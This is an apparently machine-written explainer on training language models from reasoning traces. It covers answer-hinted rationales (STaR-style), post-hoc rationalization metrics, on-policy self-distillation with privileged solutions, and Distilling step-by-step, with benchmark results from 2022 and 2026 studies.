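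Hinted traces also did harm when the teacher and student came from different model families. A Qwen3-8B student scored 14.8 points lower when trained on hinted traces from Llama-Nemotron-8B than when trained on answer-blind traces from the same teacher. With GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, the gap was 10.2 points. In programming, where the hint was a reference solution and the filter ran tests, hinted traces lowered the score on the MBPP+ benchmark by 9.5 points.

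### The early answer

Lee and colleagues next kept the answer visible and changed the instruction. The last two rows use neutral instructions, under the study's own labels.

| Instruction to the generator | Student's MATH-500 accuracy | Loss against answer-blind, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Derive from scratch and give the answer only at the end | 90.7% | 4.3 |
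| "Final-check" | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| "Out-of-band" | 94.3% | 0.7 |

(The losses are calculated from unrounded scores.) Most of the damage thus came from asking the model to work toward the answer, and little from showing it the answer. The two smallest losses may be slight underestimates because the team used a different memory setting for those students. An answer-blind student trained once with that setting scored 96.2%, about a point above the usual reference.

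The instruction changed where the answer first appeared. When Qwen3-8B wrote toward a known answer, 47.4% of its traces stated that answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. So did 26.6% of answer-blind traces, presumably because a model sometimes finds the answer quickly and spends the rest of the trace checking it.

To see whether these early statements mattered, the team split the hinted traces into 438 that gave the answer in their first fifth and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each group. They also trained students on the answer-blind traces for the same two sets of problems, in case one set was harder to learn from.

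| Where the hinted trace gives the answer | Student of hinted traces | Student of answer-blind traces for the same problems |
|---|---|---|
| In the first fifth | 64.2% | 94.0% |
| Later or never | 86.2% | 94.8% |

The choice of problems made almost no difference. After correcting for it, training on rationales that stated the answer early lost an extra 21.2 points in this run, and the average over three runs was 16.9. Training on rationales that stated it later still lost 8.6 points, so a filter that discards rationales with early answers would recover only part of the loss.

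The team then deleted the line in each of the 438 traces where the correct answer first appeared, which removed about 1.4% of a typical trace. A student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8%, recovering 83% of the gap between 64.2% and 94.0%, so the remaining text must have been mostly usable. The deleted line would have taught the student to state an answer before working it out, which it can do during a test only by guessing.

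The students' own traces fit this explanation. With no answer in view, the student trained on hinted traces stated its eventual answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, against 36.5% for the student trained on answer-blind traces. It did so in 74.2% of its wrong traces and 44.7% of its correct ones, as one would expect if it often committed to a bad guess. Hard problems might also cause both early guesses and wrong answers, but on problems that both students and the original model had solved, the student trained on hinted traces still stated its answer early more often (45.2% against 35.8%).

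### Mixing in hinted rationales, and predicting the harm

STaR uses hints only for failed questions, so Lee and colleagues also tested that arrangement. They trained one student only on correct traces that Qwen3-8B wrote without seeing the answer, and another on the same traces plus hinted ones for the problems Qwen3-8B had failed. The hinted traces made up 45.8% of the second training set and lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, from 95.2% to 91.2%. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a weaker model, they made up 27.6% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. In both cases the hinted traces added new problems to the training set, but this did not make up for the harm.

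How much accuracy a model loses from training on hinted traces seems to depend on how strongly the hint changes its writing. For eight reasoning models, the team measured how much more often the model stated the answer early when it could see it, and how much accuracy it lost after training on the hinted traces. The correlation between the two was 0.96. Qwen3-4B stated the answer early 26.6 percentage points more often with a hint and lost 29.2 points of accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B hardly changed its writing and lost 1.2 points. For Llama-Nemotron-8B, the team predicted a loss of 17.4 points before training and measured 17.6 afterward. A developer could therefore screen a teacher by comparing small samples of its traces generated with and without answers.

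The harm did not appear on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, the student trained on hinted traces scored 40.2% and the other 37.6%. On a sample of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 54.0% and 54.8%. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. But both students had trained on the mathematics problems, so these results don't show the effect of training on hinted rationales for multiple-choice questions.

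### Telling the model to hide the answer

If early answers cause the problem, an obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested this on open-ended chatbot requests, where the answer is a whole written response and the model must supply the reasoning behind it. They measured a rationale's dependence on the answer, which they call anchoring, in three ways.

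Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that reappear in the rationale. It excludes words from the question and gives rare words more weight. A rationale can score low and still depend on the answer, because the model may paraphrase the answer.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer guides the writing, token by token. It uses entropy, H, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token:

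average over all tokens of [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)]

The score is high if seeing the answer makes the model much more certain about what to write next. A student model will have to write the same text without seeing the answer.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how much the finished rationale reveals about the answer. Let ℓ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The score is

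[ℓ(answer | question, rationale) − ℓ(answer | question)] / −ℓ(answer | question)

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. If ℓ is −2 given the question and −0.5 after the rationale, the score is 0.75. Sound reasoning should also make its conclusion more predictable, so only an unusually high score is suspicious.

The table gives the scores on a scale with a rationale written without seeing the answer at the low end and the answer's own text at the high end. The last two columns show Qwen3-8B's results after training on rationales that a much larger model wrote under each instruction. ArenaHard consists of open-ended requests, and MultiChallenge tests multi-turn conversations.

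| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for reasoning | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 38.2 |
| Hide the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 35.5 |
| Hide it, with stronger warnings | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 33.0 |
| Write an abstract skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 56.3 | 39.4 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the shared words but increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who think of a white bear more after being told not to, because they must keep the bear in mind to avoid it. The entropy scores show greater dependence on the answer, but they cannot show whether the model is keeping the answer in mind to avoid it. Results for students were also mixed: they did slightly better on ArenaHard and clearly worse in long conversations.

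The skeleton gives the model something other than the answer to follow. The model first writes a list of steps with labels such as plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate and backtrack. Each step has a short description that omits results, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full rationale from this list. All three scores fell, even though the model can see the answer at both stages. Fine-tuning the teacher to reliably follow the format raised the student's ArenaHard score further, from 56.3 to 59.5.

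Peng and colleagues also compared these rationales with answer-blind ones on a subset of 16,000 requests. The student trained on answer-blind rationales scored 45.2 on ArenaHard, compared with 44.0 for the student trained on plain hinted rationales and 48.2 for the one trained on skeleton rationales. Showing the model the answer can therefore help if the model plans without it, although the skeleton student probably also benefited from the high-quality responses that came with the requests.

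Their most dramatic result is harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on plain hinted rationales. Using skeletons raised the score only to 40.0%, or 44.2% with the fine-tuned teacher. The training data had little mathematics at that level, and no model trained on rationales written without the answer was tested on AIME 2025, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the hints and how much from unsuitable training data.

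In the study by Lee and colleagues, an instruction to hold the answer back recovered most of the loss. But it also told the model to derive the answer from scratch, and it did less well than the two neutral instructions. Although the finding seems to conflict with the other 2026 study, both results are compatible with the view that a model should get a different task, and that forbidding it to mention the answer adds little.

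### Hints only after failure

Two other methods from 2026 use hints only on problems that the model fails, and limit what the hint can do. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B attempt 919 problems from past AIME competitions 30 times each. If fewer than 15 attempts succeeded, the model tried 30 more times with the answer in view. If at most one succeeded, they repaired ten of the failed attempts. They found the step in the first third of each attempt where the model's uncertainty rose most sharply, kept the text before it, and had the model continue from there with the answer in view. Much of a repaired rationale's opening was therefore written without the answer in view.

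A filter then looks for sudden jumps to the answer. For each step, it calculates

perplexity of the step / remaining uncertainty about the correct answer after the step

Perplexity is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. The ratio is therefore high for a step that is unlikely given the preceding text but makes the answer nearly certain, such as "since the reference answer is 36, the final answer is 36". Zhang and colleagues discard the 20% of rationales whose ratio peaks highest. The student model trains first on rationales written without the answer, then adds the hinted ones, and finally the repaired ones.

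Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct reached 54.0% on AIME 2024 with HEAL, compared with 34.2% with answer-blind sampling using the same number of attempts and 36.5% with another method that trains in order of difficulty. Without the filter, HEAL still reached 42.1%, about 12 points lower than with it, so hinted rationales for hard problems apparently helped this student despite their flaws.

GPT-5.4 judged samples of 30 rationales from each source. It found serious errors or shortcuts in 1 of the answer-blind rationales, 5 of the hinted ones and 8 of the repaired ones. After filtering, the counts for hinted and repaired rationales fell to 2 and 3. Of 30 rationales that the filter had rejected, 13 were acceptable, so the filter also discards usable text. These samples are too small to give precise rates.

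*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde et al., 2026) applies a similar idea during RL, using complete reference solutions. RGPO first goes through the data once without hints. If all attempts at a problem fail, it reveals the first part of the reference solution on the next pass, and it reveals more after further failures. After a success, it shortens the hint again. The model also continues to make attempts without hints, and RGPO keeps a hinted solution only if it earns a higher reward than all the unhinted ones. It then trains the model to write that solution from the problem alone.

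A hint is useful whenever it raises the model's chance of solving a problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time without a hint and 30% of the time with one, eight attempts without the hint have a 7.7% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 77% for four attempts without it and four with it.

In a simulation, Phan and colleagues made the reference solutions wrong for three of the eight kinds of difficult decision. GRPO without hints solved none of the hard test problems, and training directly on the reference solutions solved 12.8%. RGPO solved 99.5% after accepting an average of only 7.4 hinted solutions per run. Without the reward condition, it did no better than training on the references. A model trained with the full solution always in view fell to chance when the solution was removed.

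Qwen2.5-3B trained with RGPO averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7% for GRPO and 21.8% for the best earlier method that uses guidance. An unsound solution can still pass, but partial hints make this less likely because they usually stop before the answer.

### Do the results from 2022 and 2026 conflict?

Zelikman and colleagues compared having hinted rationales for problems the model had failed with having no rationales for them. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues compared hinted rationales with answer-blind ones for problems the model could already solve. Hinted rationales could be better than none and still worse than answer-blind ones.

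The conflict is more direct in their test of STaR-style hints, where adding hinted rationales reduced accuracy. Neither study tested why, so the explanation that follows is an inference.

One likely reason is the strength of the model. GPT-J could barely reason in writing, so it could learn from almost any coherent example. Qwen3-8B had already learned to search for answers and check them, and training on hinted traces could disrupt those habits. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is in between. Its MATH-500 score rose from 79.6% to 82.4% after training on hinted traces, but to 89.7% after training on answer-blind traces for the same problems. HEAL's large gains also came with student models that had much room to improve. Strength cannot be the whole explanation, though, because adding hinted traces still lowered the weaker DeepSeek model's score by 1.5 points. The proportion of hinted rationales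 may matter too. They made up about 10% of GPT-J's final training set for CommonsenseQA, compared with 27.6% and 45.8% in the 2026 tests.

The type of task is another possible reason. A CommonsenseQA question lists the correct answer among its choices, and a short rationale mainly has to justify one of them, so naming it early gives away little. In a competition problem, the student must derive a number that isn't in the question. Addition also requires a derivation, and hints helped GPT-J there. But its working followed a fixed format, one digit at a time, which left little room to state the sum early. Where the answer appears in the rationale may therefore matter more than whether the task is to select or derive it.

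The multiple-choice tests support this only weakly. The students in them had trained on mathematics and may not have reasoned at full length. The original Qwen3-8B scored 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond in Lee and colleagues' tests, but 58.1% in Peng and colleagues'.

The study by Lee and colleagues has other limits. Its 935 problems all had correct answer-blind traces. Developers would most want hints for problems without such traces, and only the STaR-style test covers those. Six of the eight models in the correlation had a single training run for each kind of trace, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. The team excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students fell below 5% accuracy. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from Qwen3-8B's traces, the loss was 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points in three runs. All the students learned by supervised fine-tuning, so the losses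 may not carry over to RL methods such as RGPO. Training a weak model on answer-blind and hinted rationales for the same commonsense questions would separate the effect of the model from that of the task, but neither this study nor the one from 2022 did so.

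## Can a model that has seen the solution grade its own attempts?

In the methods described so far, a model that knew the answer wrote text for a student to learn from, and the text often revealed the answer. The informed model could instead only grade what the student writes. In on-policy distillation, developers already use a larger model to grade the student's writing. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) lists Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose training included this method.

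In on-policy distillation, the student attempts a problem, and at every position in the attempt the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, given the problem and the student's text so far. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student thus learns from its own text and gets feedback on every token. In supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text, the student never practices continuing from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning it does, but it gets only one reward for a whole attempt.

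### Two ways to measure the gap

The feedback depends on how training measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Let p_T(v) and p_S(v) be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v:

forward KL = Σ p_T(v) · log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

reverse KL = Σ p_S(v) · log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

Both sums run over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens, "so" and "wait", are possible at some point. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

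forward KL = 0.8 · log(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.01) ≈ −0.17 + 0.60 = 0.43 nats

reverse KL = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.8) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.2) ≈ 0.21 − 0.03 = 0.18 nats

The forward KL is larger because it weights the neglected "wait" by the teacher's 0.2, while the reverse KL weights it by the student's 0.01. In this example, the first training step on forward KL pushes "wait" up about six times as hard. As Robert and Qader (2026) explain in their review *One Symptom, Three Levers*, forward KL makes a student cover everything the teacher finds plausible, and reverse KL lets it settle on one option. (The choice also affects which of the teacher's errors a student inherits.)

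### One model in two roles

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a larger model. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the teacher is a frozen copy of the student from before training. The teacher's prompt contains privileged information, here a worked solution that the student never sees.

In one example, the student's prompt asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher's prompt adds the solution (the derivative is 6x + 2, which gives 14) and asks for a new solution in the teacher's own way. The teacher never writes one. The student's attempt goes where the teacher's reply would start, and a single pass through the network gives the teacher's probabilities at every position. The loss is

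loss = (1/N) Σₜ KL( p₀(· | x, z, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the problem, z the worked solution and y the student's attempt, which has N tokens. The frozen teacher is p₀, the student is p, and the dot stands for every possible next token. KL is the forward KL divergence. Zhao and colleagues also cap how much any one vocabulary entry can contribute, because stylistic words otherwise outweigh the mathematics.

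Unlike training on written rationalizations, OPSD uses the student's own text, including wrong attempts, and has no answer filter. The teacher cannot insert "the answer is 149" into an attempt, but the answer can still leak into the training signal because the teacher can give those words a high probability wherever they might come next.

The table gives the original results for three Qwen3 models, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition.

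| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| 4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| 8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

The "best" columns use whichever saved version of the model scored highest on each test, which inflates both methods' scores. At the fixed step, OPSD clearly beat GRPO's best only with the smallest model. But OPSD used much less compute, because it needed one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO needed eight of up to 16,000. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, ran 50 steps of each method on Qwen3-8B, which took 2.18 GPU-hours for OPSD and 279.64 for GRPO. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 64.1% to 60.8% with OPSD and 63.4% with GRPO.

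The advantage of forward KL over reverse KL was not consistent across models either. In the original tests on AIME 2025, forward KL raised the 1.7B model's score from 36.7% to 41.1% in 100 steps, while reverse KL lowered it to 35.0%. When Li and colleagues tried both on seven models, Qwen3-4B lost 4.4 points with forward KL and 30.3 with reverse KL, but a version of Qwen3-4B built only for long reasoning lost 9.6 points with forward KL and 1.2 with reverse KL.

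### Taking the solution away

Qwen3 models can write a long reasoning trace before the answer (thinking on) or reply more directly (thinking off). Qwen3-8B scores about 76% on AIME 2024 with thinking on and about 25% with it off. Zhao and colleagues got their best results with the teacher's thinking on and the student's off during training. Their teacher therefore had both the solution and the benefit of thinking mode, while the student had neither.

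In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) isolated the effect of the solution by giving it to one teacher but not the other, with thinking on for both teachers and off for their students. Each student trained on the same 3,200 problems, with three runs per condition, and took five competition tests with thinking off. After 100 steps, the students whose teacher had seen only the problem were ahead by 1.36 points at 1.7B parameters, 15.21 at 4B and 8.60 at 8B, though the 1.7B difference could be chance. At step 20, the students whose teacher had seen the solution were still ahead by one to two points, so their disadvantage developed later in training. When the students took the tests with thinking on, the differences were small and neither group was consistently ahead.

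Qiu and Agarwal call this pattern "reasoning arbitrage". In their account, the model could already do the reasoning with thinking on, and it becomes better at using that reasoning with thinking off.

Two other audits turned thinking off for both teacher and student, which removes this source of improvement. They gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026), the prompt stated that the example was neither a solution nor a hint.

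| Qwen3-8B, thinking off throughout | Before training | Correct solution | Another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ichihara and colleagues, average of three tests | 20.4% | 31.1% | 41.4% |
| Shrestha and Tessier, average of four tests | 35.6% | 59.5% | 67.6% |

Worked solutions from other areas of mathematics were about as effective as ones from the same area, but physics examples sharply reduced accuracy and caused many replies to get stuck repeating themselves. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a worked example changes how the teacher writes, and that the student learns this behavior.

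The result of the control, in which the teacher saw only the problem, is harder to explain. Qwen3-4B fell from 23.2% to 1.2% on AIME 2024 after this training. The teacher had the same weights and mode as the student, so training should have had no effect. Perhaps the two prompts differed in wording or layout. If so, the same flaw could affect the other comparisons.

The large gains with thinking off on both sides also conflict with other audits. Qiu and Agarwal found no lasting gain in that setting, and Li and colleagues found that the average for three Qwen3 models fell from 15.8% to 15.2%. The audits differed in other settings. Shrestha and Tessier, for example, capped each vocabulary entry's contribution at 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.05 and allowed attempts of up to 4,096 tokens, while the other two audits allowed 1,024. None of these comparisons isolates which setting caused the different results.

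Li and colleagues also varied the information given to the teacher for five models, using the same mode for teacher and student. Before training, the models averaged 49.6% on four competition tests.

| What the teacher sees | Attempts of up to 256 tokens | Attempts of up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 50.5% | 48.6% |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | 48.9% | 48.5% |
| Correct answer only | 45.9% | 44.6% |

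Showing the teacher an unrelated solution did less harm than showing it only the correct answer. The full solution scored highest, but its lead over the unrelated one was tiny with longer attempts. Only one of the six combinations improved on the untrained models. Whether the answer was correct also hardly mattered. On problems with integer answers, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when the teacher received the right answers, and to 42.2% when it received wrong ones produced by a fixed rule.

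### Solving is easier than grading

A teacher model that has seen the solution can use it to solve more problems. For each of three models, Qiu and Agarwal picked problems that the model had failed in all 12 attempts. The 4B model succeeded in 64.2% of new attempts when given the solution, compared with 1.1% without it, although a third of the successes they audited across the three models closely copied the solution. Seeing the solution also raised the teacher's success rate from 66.0% to 88.5% when it continued a student's attempt from just after an error.

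Teacher models that had seen the solution usually missed errors in an attempt. Qiu and Agarwal took 200 attempts per model and made two openings from each, one ending before the first error and one ending after it. With the solution in view, the teachers flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the openings that contained an error. They judged both openings correctly in at most 13% of pairs, and seeing the solution did not reliably improve this result. A teacher can use the solution to finish a problem without locating the mistake.

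OPSD trains on probabilities rather than verdicts, so the team also tested whether the probabilities worked as grades. If they did, the teacher would disagree more with wrong attempts than with right ones, but in most settings the size of the disagreement separated the two little better than chance. In another test, the student wrote four continuations from a point just before an error, and the team chose among them using either the student's own preference or the informed teacher's. Using the teacher's preference raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% at 1.7B but made no reliable difference at 4B or 8B.

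Better corrections may not be enough either. In a small pilot, Qiu and Agarwal trained student models on verified corrections of their own errors. The students became better at predicting held-out corrections but recovered from errors less often than students trained with ordinary OPSD.

### When the teacher stops hesitating

The results are worse for models that write long reasoning traces throughout training. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) applied OPSD to five such models, and all five lost between 0.8 and 6.4 points of accuracy. In the clearest comparison, Qwen3-8B graded Qwen3-1.7B, which started at 37.2% accuracy. The smaller model rose to 39.2% when the grader saw only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the grader also saw the solution.

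One explanation is that a teacher model given the answer doesn't need to express doubt or check its work. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often ten words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", appeared in traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On problems that the model solved at most half the time, its traces averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 of these words. When the model was given a full solution, its traces averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 of these words.

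The team then fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct unguided traces or 800 correct guided ones. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% with the unguided traces and to 20.2% with the guided ones. Accuracy on the same test also fell by about 40% when the student wrote its own attempts and a teacher with the full solution graded them. The drop was smaller when the team removed the long reasoning from the teacher's copy of the solution.

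In the two-token example, the student would learn to write "wait" more often. A teacher given the solution might assign "wait" a probability of 0.001, and the same training would make the word rarer. Kaur and colleagues found this kind of reversal at points where a student had reconsidered its work. There, the training signal favored words like "wait" when the teacher hadn't been given the solution and penalized them when it had. The trained students wrote fewer such words and shorter traces. They did about as well as before, or better, when limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, but worse when they could write at length.

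Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on part of this account in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* They confirmed that the same teacher and solution can help a student that answers directly during training and harm one that writes long traces. But their informed teachers discouraged words of reconsideration in both cases, so that discouragement alone cannot explain why only one student got worse. Leaving those words out of the loss barely changed how often students used them and did not improve accuracy. However, they ran this test only on students that answered directly, so discouraging reconsideration could still be part of what harms students that write long traces.

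### Showing the teacher less

Seeing a solution also ties the teacher's predictions to that solution's approach. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, gave a teacher two correct solutions to the same problem, one at a time, and compared its predictions on the same student text. In one example, the teacher's five most probable next tokens under one solution shared only one token with its top five under the other. To reduce this dependence, they hide random parts of a solution, repeat this several times and average the teacher's probabilities. They prove that this average is the best target under forward KL for a student that has to match the teacher's predictions for all the partial versions at once. For 80.4% of 500 problems, using four partial versions per solution made the teacher's predictions depend less on which solution it was given. Students trained this way also did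 better than students trained with full solutions.

Other repairs rewrite the solution before the teacher sees it. In *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a larger model turn each solution into a starting state, a goal, constraints and a sequence of steps. Students whose teachers saw this outline averaged 1.8 to 2.6 points above ordinary OPSD at three model sizes. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) went further and tried a named strategy, a general framing of the problem, or just the problem's category. The best of these beat the full solution by 1.4 points at 4B and 1.6 at 8B, but the full solution stayed slightly ahead at 1.7B.

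These gains are hard to attribute to better information about the solution. A category label of about 18 tokens beat the full solution by 1.2 points at 4B and 0.6 at 8B. Neither paper's main comparison includes a teacher that sees only the problem, the condition that did so well in Qiu and Agarwal's audit. Both papers also select the best saved versions by test score, on tests of 30 problems each. Robert and Qader warn that a single problem can move such a score by more than three points. Both papers average over 12 attempts per problem, which reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

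*Steering the Teacher* (2026) keeps the full solution but changes the teacher's internal activations. This is meant to make the teacher less likely to refer to the solution and to keep it reconsidering its reasoning.

### Where the solution still helps

The content of the solution seems to matter in some settings. Zhang, Chow and colleagues wrote six versions of the privileged information for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a complete reasoning trace, and compared a teacher that saw each version with one that saw only the problem. Thinking was on for the teacher, off for the student during training, and on for the tests. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points when its teacher saw no solution and 3.1 when it saw a polished one, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons. For SmolLM3-3B, a full trace added 2.0 points halfway through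 training, but by the end all the students that the team compared had fallen below their starting point.

In this audit, unlike the two with thinking off, solutions to other problems gave worse results than matching solutions, by about two points in two single-run comparisons. The value of a matching solution may therefore depend on the model and on whether thinking is on.

The strongest evidence that the solution helps comes from training with thinking on for both teacher and student. Without the solution, the teacher's predictions would initially be identical to the student's, so the loss would be zero and the student would learn nothing. Any improvement must therefore come from the solution. Qiu and Agarwal compared ordinary OPSD in this setting with Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from the solution and keeps the target close to the original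 model's predictions. After 100 steps, ordinary OPSD had lowered the three Qwen3 models' accuracy by 1.92 to 3.57 points, while Purified OPSD had raised it by 0.74 to 1.86. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model from another family, rose from 55.8% to 58.5% with purified targets but fell to 52.4% with ordinary ones.

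## How is a large model's reasoning passed to a small one?

In on-policy distillation, the teacher must run throughout training to grade each new attempt by the student. Developers can instead have a large model write its rationales once, store them, and fine-tune any number of small students on the stored text. Where they place the rationale in each training example determines what the student must write when people use it.

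### Four places for a rationale

| Place | What the student learns | What happens in use |
|---|---|---|
| Extra input | to write the answer after reading the question and a rationale | a large model writes a rationale for every new question, then the student answers |
| Before the answer | to write the rationale, then the answer | the student writes both |
| After the answer | to write the answer, then the rationale | the student can stop after the answer |
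| Separate task | to write the answer to one prompt and the rationale to another | the student writes only the answer |

Rajani and colleagues' classifier read explanations as extra input. This gives the small model less to do, but Hsieh and colleagues object that the large model must still run whenever the small one is used, which removes the main reason for training a small one.

A student that writes the rationale first can draw on its own steps, as in the carpet problem, but generating each token takes time and computation. The other two arrangements take no more of either than a bare answer. In those, the student answers without any written steps, so the benefit must come from how training on the rationales changed its weights.

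### Distilling step-by-step

Hsieh and colleagues chose the separate task. Their teacher was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and their students were T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion. The method, Distilling step-by-step, works as follows:

1. Write about ten examples for the task, each with a question, a rationale and an answer. Put them in front of a new question, and PaLM continues the pattern with a rationale and an answer of its own.
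2. Turn each question into two training examples. One starts with the prefix "[label]" and has the answer as its target. The other starts with "[rationale]" and has PaLM's rationale as its target.
3. Fine-tune the student on both kinds of example with the loss

L = L_label + λ L_rationale

L_label is the average loss on the answers, L_rationale is the average loss on the rationales, and λ is the weight given to the rationale loss. If λ is 0, the training is ordinary fine-tuning. For the carpet problem, the student would learn to reply to "[label]" with the answer and to "[rationale]" with the rule for areas and the product 11 × 15. When the trained student is used, every question gets the "[label]" prefix.

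The answers can come from the dataset or, if the questions are unlabeled, from PaLM. Without labels, there is no way to filter out rationales that lead to wrong answers. The formula doesn't include this filter even when labels are available, so it can pair a correct label with a rationale for a different answer.

The table shows the accuracy of the 220-million-parameter student after training on each full dataset. ANLI tests the same task as e-SNLI but is harder, and SVAMP consists of arithmetic word problems.

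| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Rationale before the answer | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Separate task, 20-billion-parameter teacher | 89.1% | 48.2% | 63.3% | 63.0% |
| Separate task, PaLM | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |

The separate task beat the other arrangements on all four datasets, but only the gain on ANLI was large. The smaller teacher, GPT-NeoX, preserved most of the gain except on SVAMP.

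With rationales, the 220-million-parameter student also needed less data. To beat ordinary fine-tuning on each full dataset, it needed 12.5% of the examples for e-SNLI, 25% for ANLI, 75% for CommonsenseQA and 80% for SVAMP.

Hsieh and colleagues also compared their students with PaLM, which answered from a few worked examples in its prompt. The smallest T5 that beat it had 220 million parameters on e-SNLI, 770 million on ANLI and SVAMP, and 11 billion on CommonsenseQA. On ANLI, the 770-million-parameter student beat PaLM with 80% of the training data, while ordinary fine-tuning of the same model did not beat it even with all of the data. Each student was specialized, having trained on thousands of examples of one task (or 800, for SVAMP), whereas PaLM had seen about ten. The score to beat on ANLI was also low, given that guessing among its three labels gives 33%.

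### Writing the rationale first

Two other groups had put the rationale before the answer a few months earlier. One of them, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, used PaLM and GPT-3 as teachers in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022). They showed the teacher the correct answer, kept only the rationales that reached it, and fine-tuned T5 models on those. On GSM8K, the 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 8.1% when trained on answers only, 18.4% on GPT-3's rationales, 19.9% on the dataset's human-written solutions, and 22.0% on PaLM's rationales.

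The student's solutions often had the right steps but wrong arithmetic. When a calculator program corrected the result of each equation, the student's score rose from 22.0% to 38.2%, while PaLM's rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

Showing PaLM the correct answer raised the share of its GSM8K rationales that ended with that answer from 60.0% to 79.4%. The team compared a sample of rationales written with and without the answer, and found that most of the benefit came from PaLM fixing a missing or wrong step, rather than keeping the same reasoning and swapping in the right answer. They did not compare student models trained on the two kinds of rationale.

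In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) used a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters as the teacher and didn't show it the correct answers. They gave it each question followed by "Let's think step by step", kept only the rationales that reached the correct answer, and fine-tuned smaller GPT-3 models on the question, rationale and answer. On some tasks they also sampled several rationales per question, 64 for MultiArith and SVAMP and 8 for the others. The table gives the results for a student model with 6.7 billion parameters.

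| Task | Teacher | Student: answers only | Student: one rationale | Student: several rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 78.9% | 15.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 64.7% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 30.3% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 40.3% | 6.1% | 6.8% | not tested |
| Date Understanding | 73.9% | 14.4% | 60.4% | 83.8% |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 50.2% | 33.8% | 64.4% | 73.3% |
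| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 53.6% | 65.2% | 55.0% | 58.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.8% | 76.2% | 56.8% | not tested |

Rationales helped most on tasks where the student must track something, such as a date or an object's position. Some of this gain may come from familiar wording, because many of the datasets use the same question templates in training and test. Ho and colleagues report that their students kept meaningful ability when no template appeared in both.

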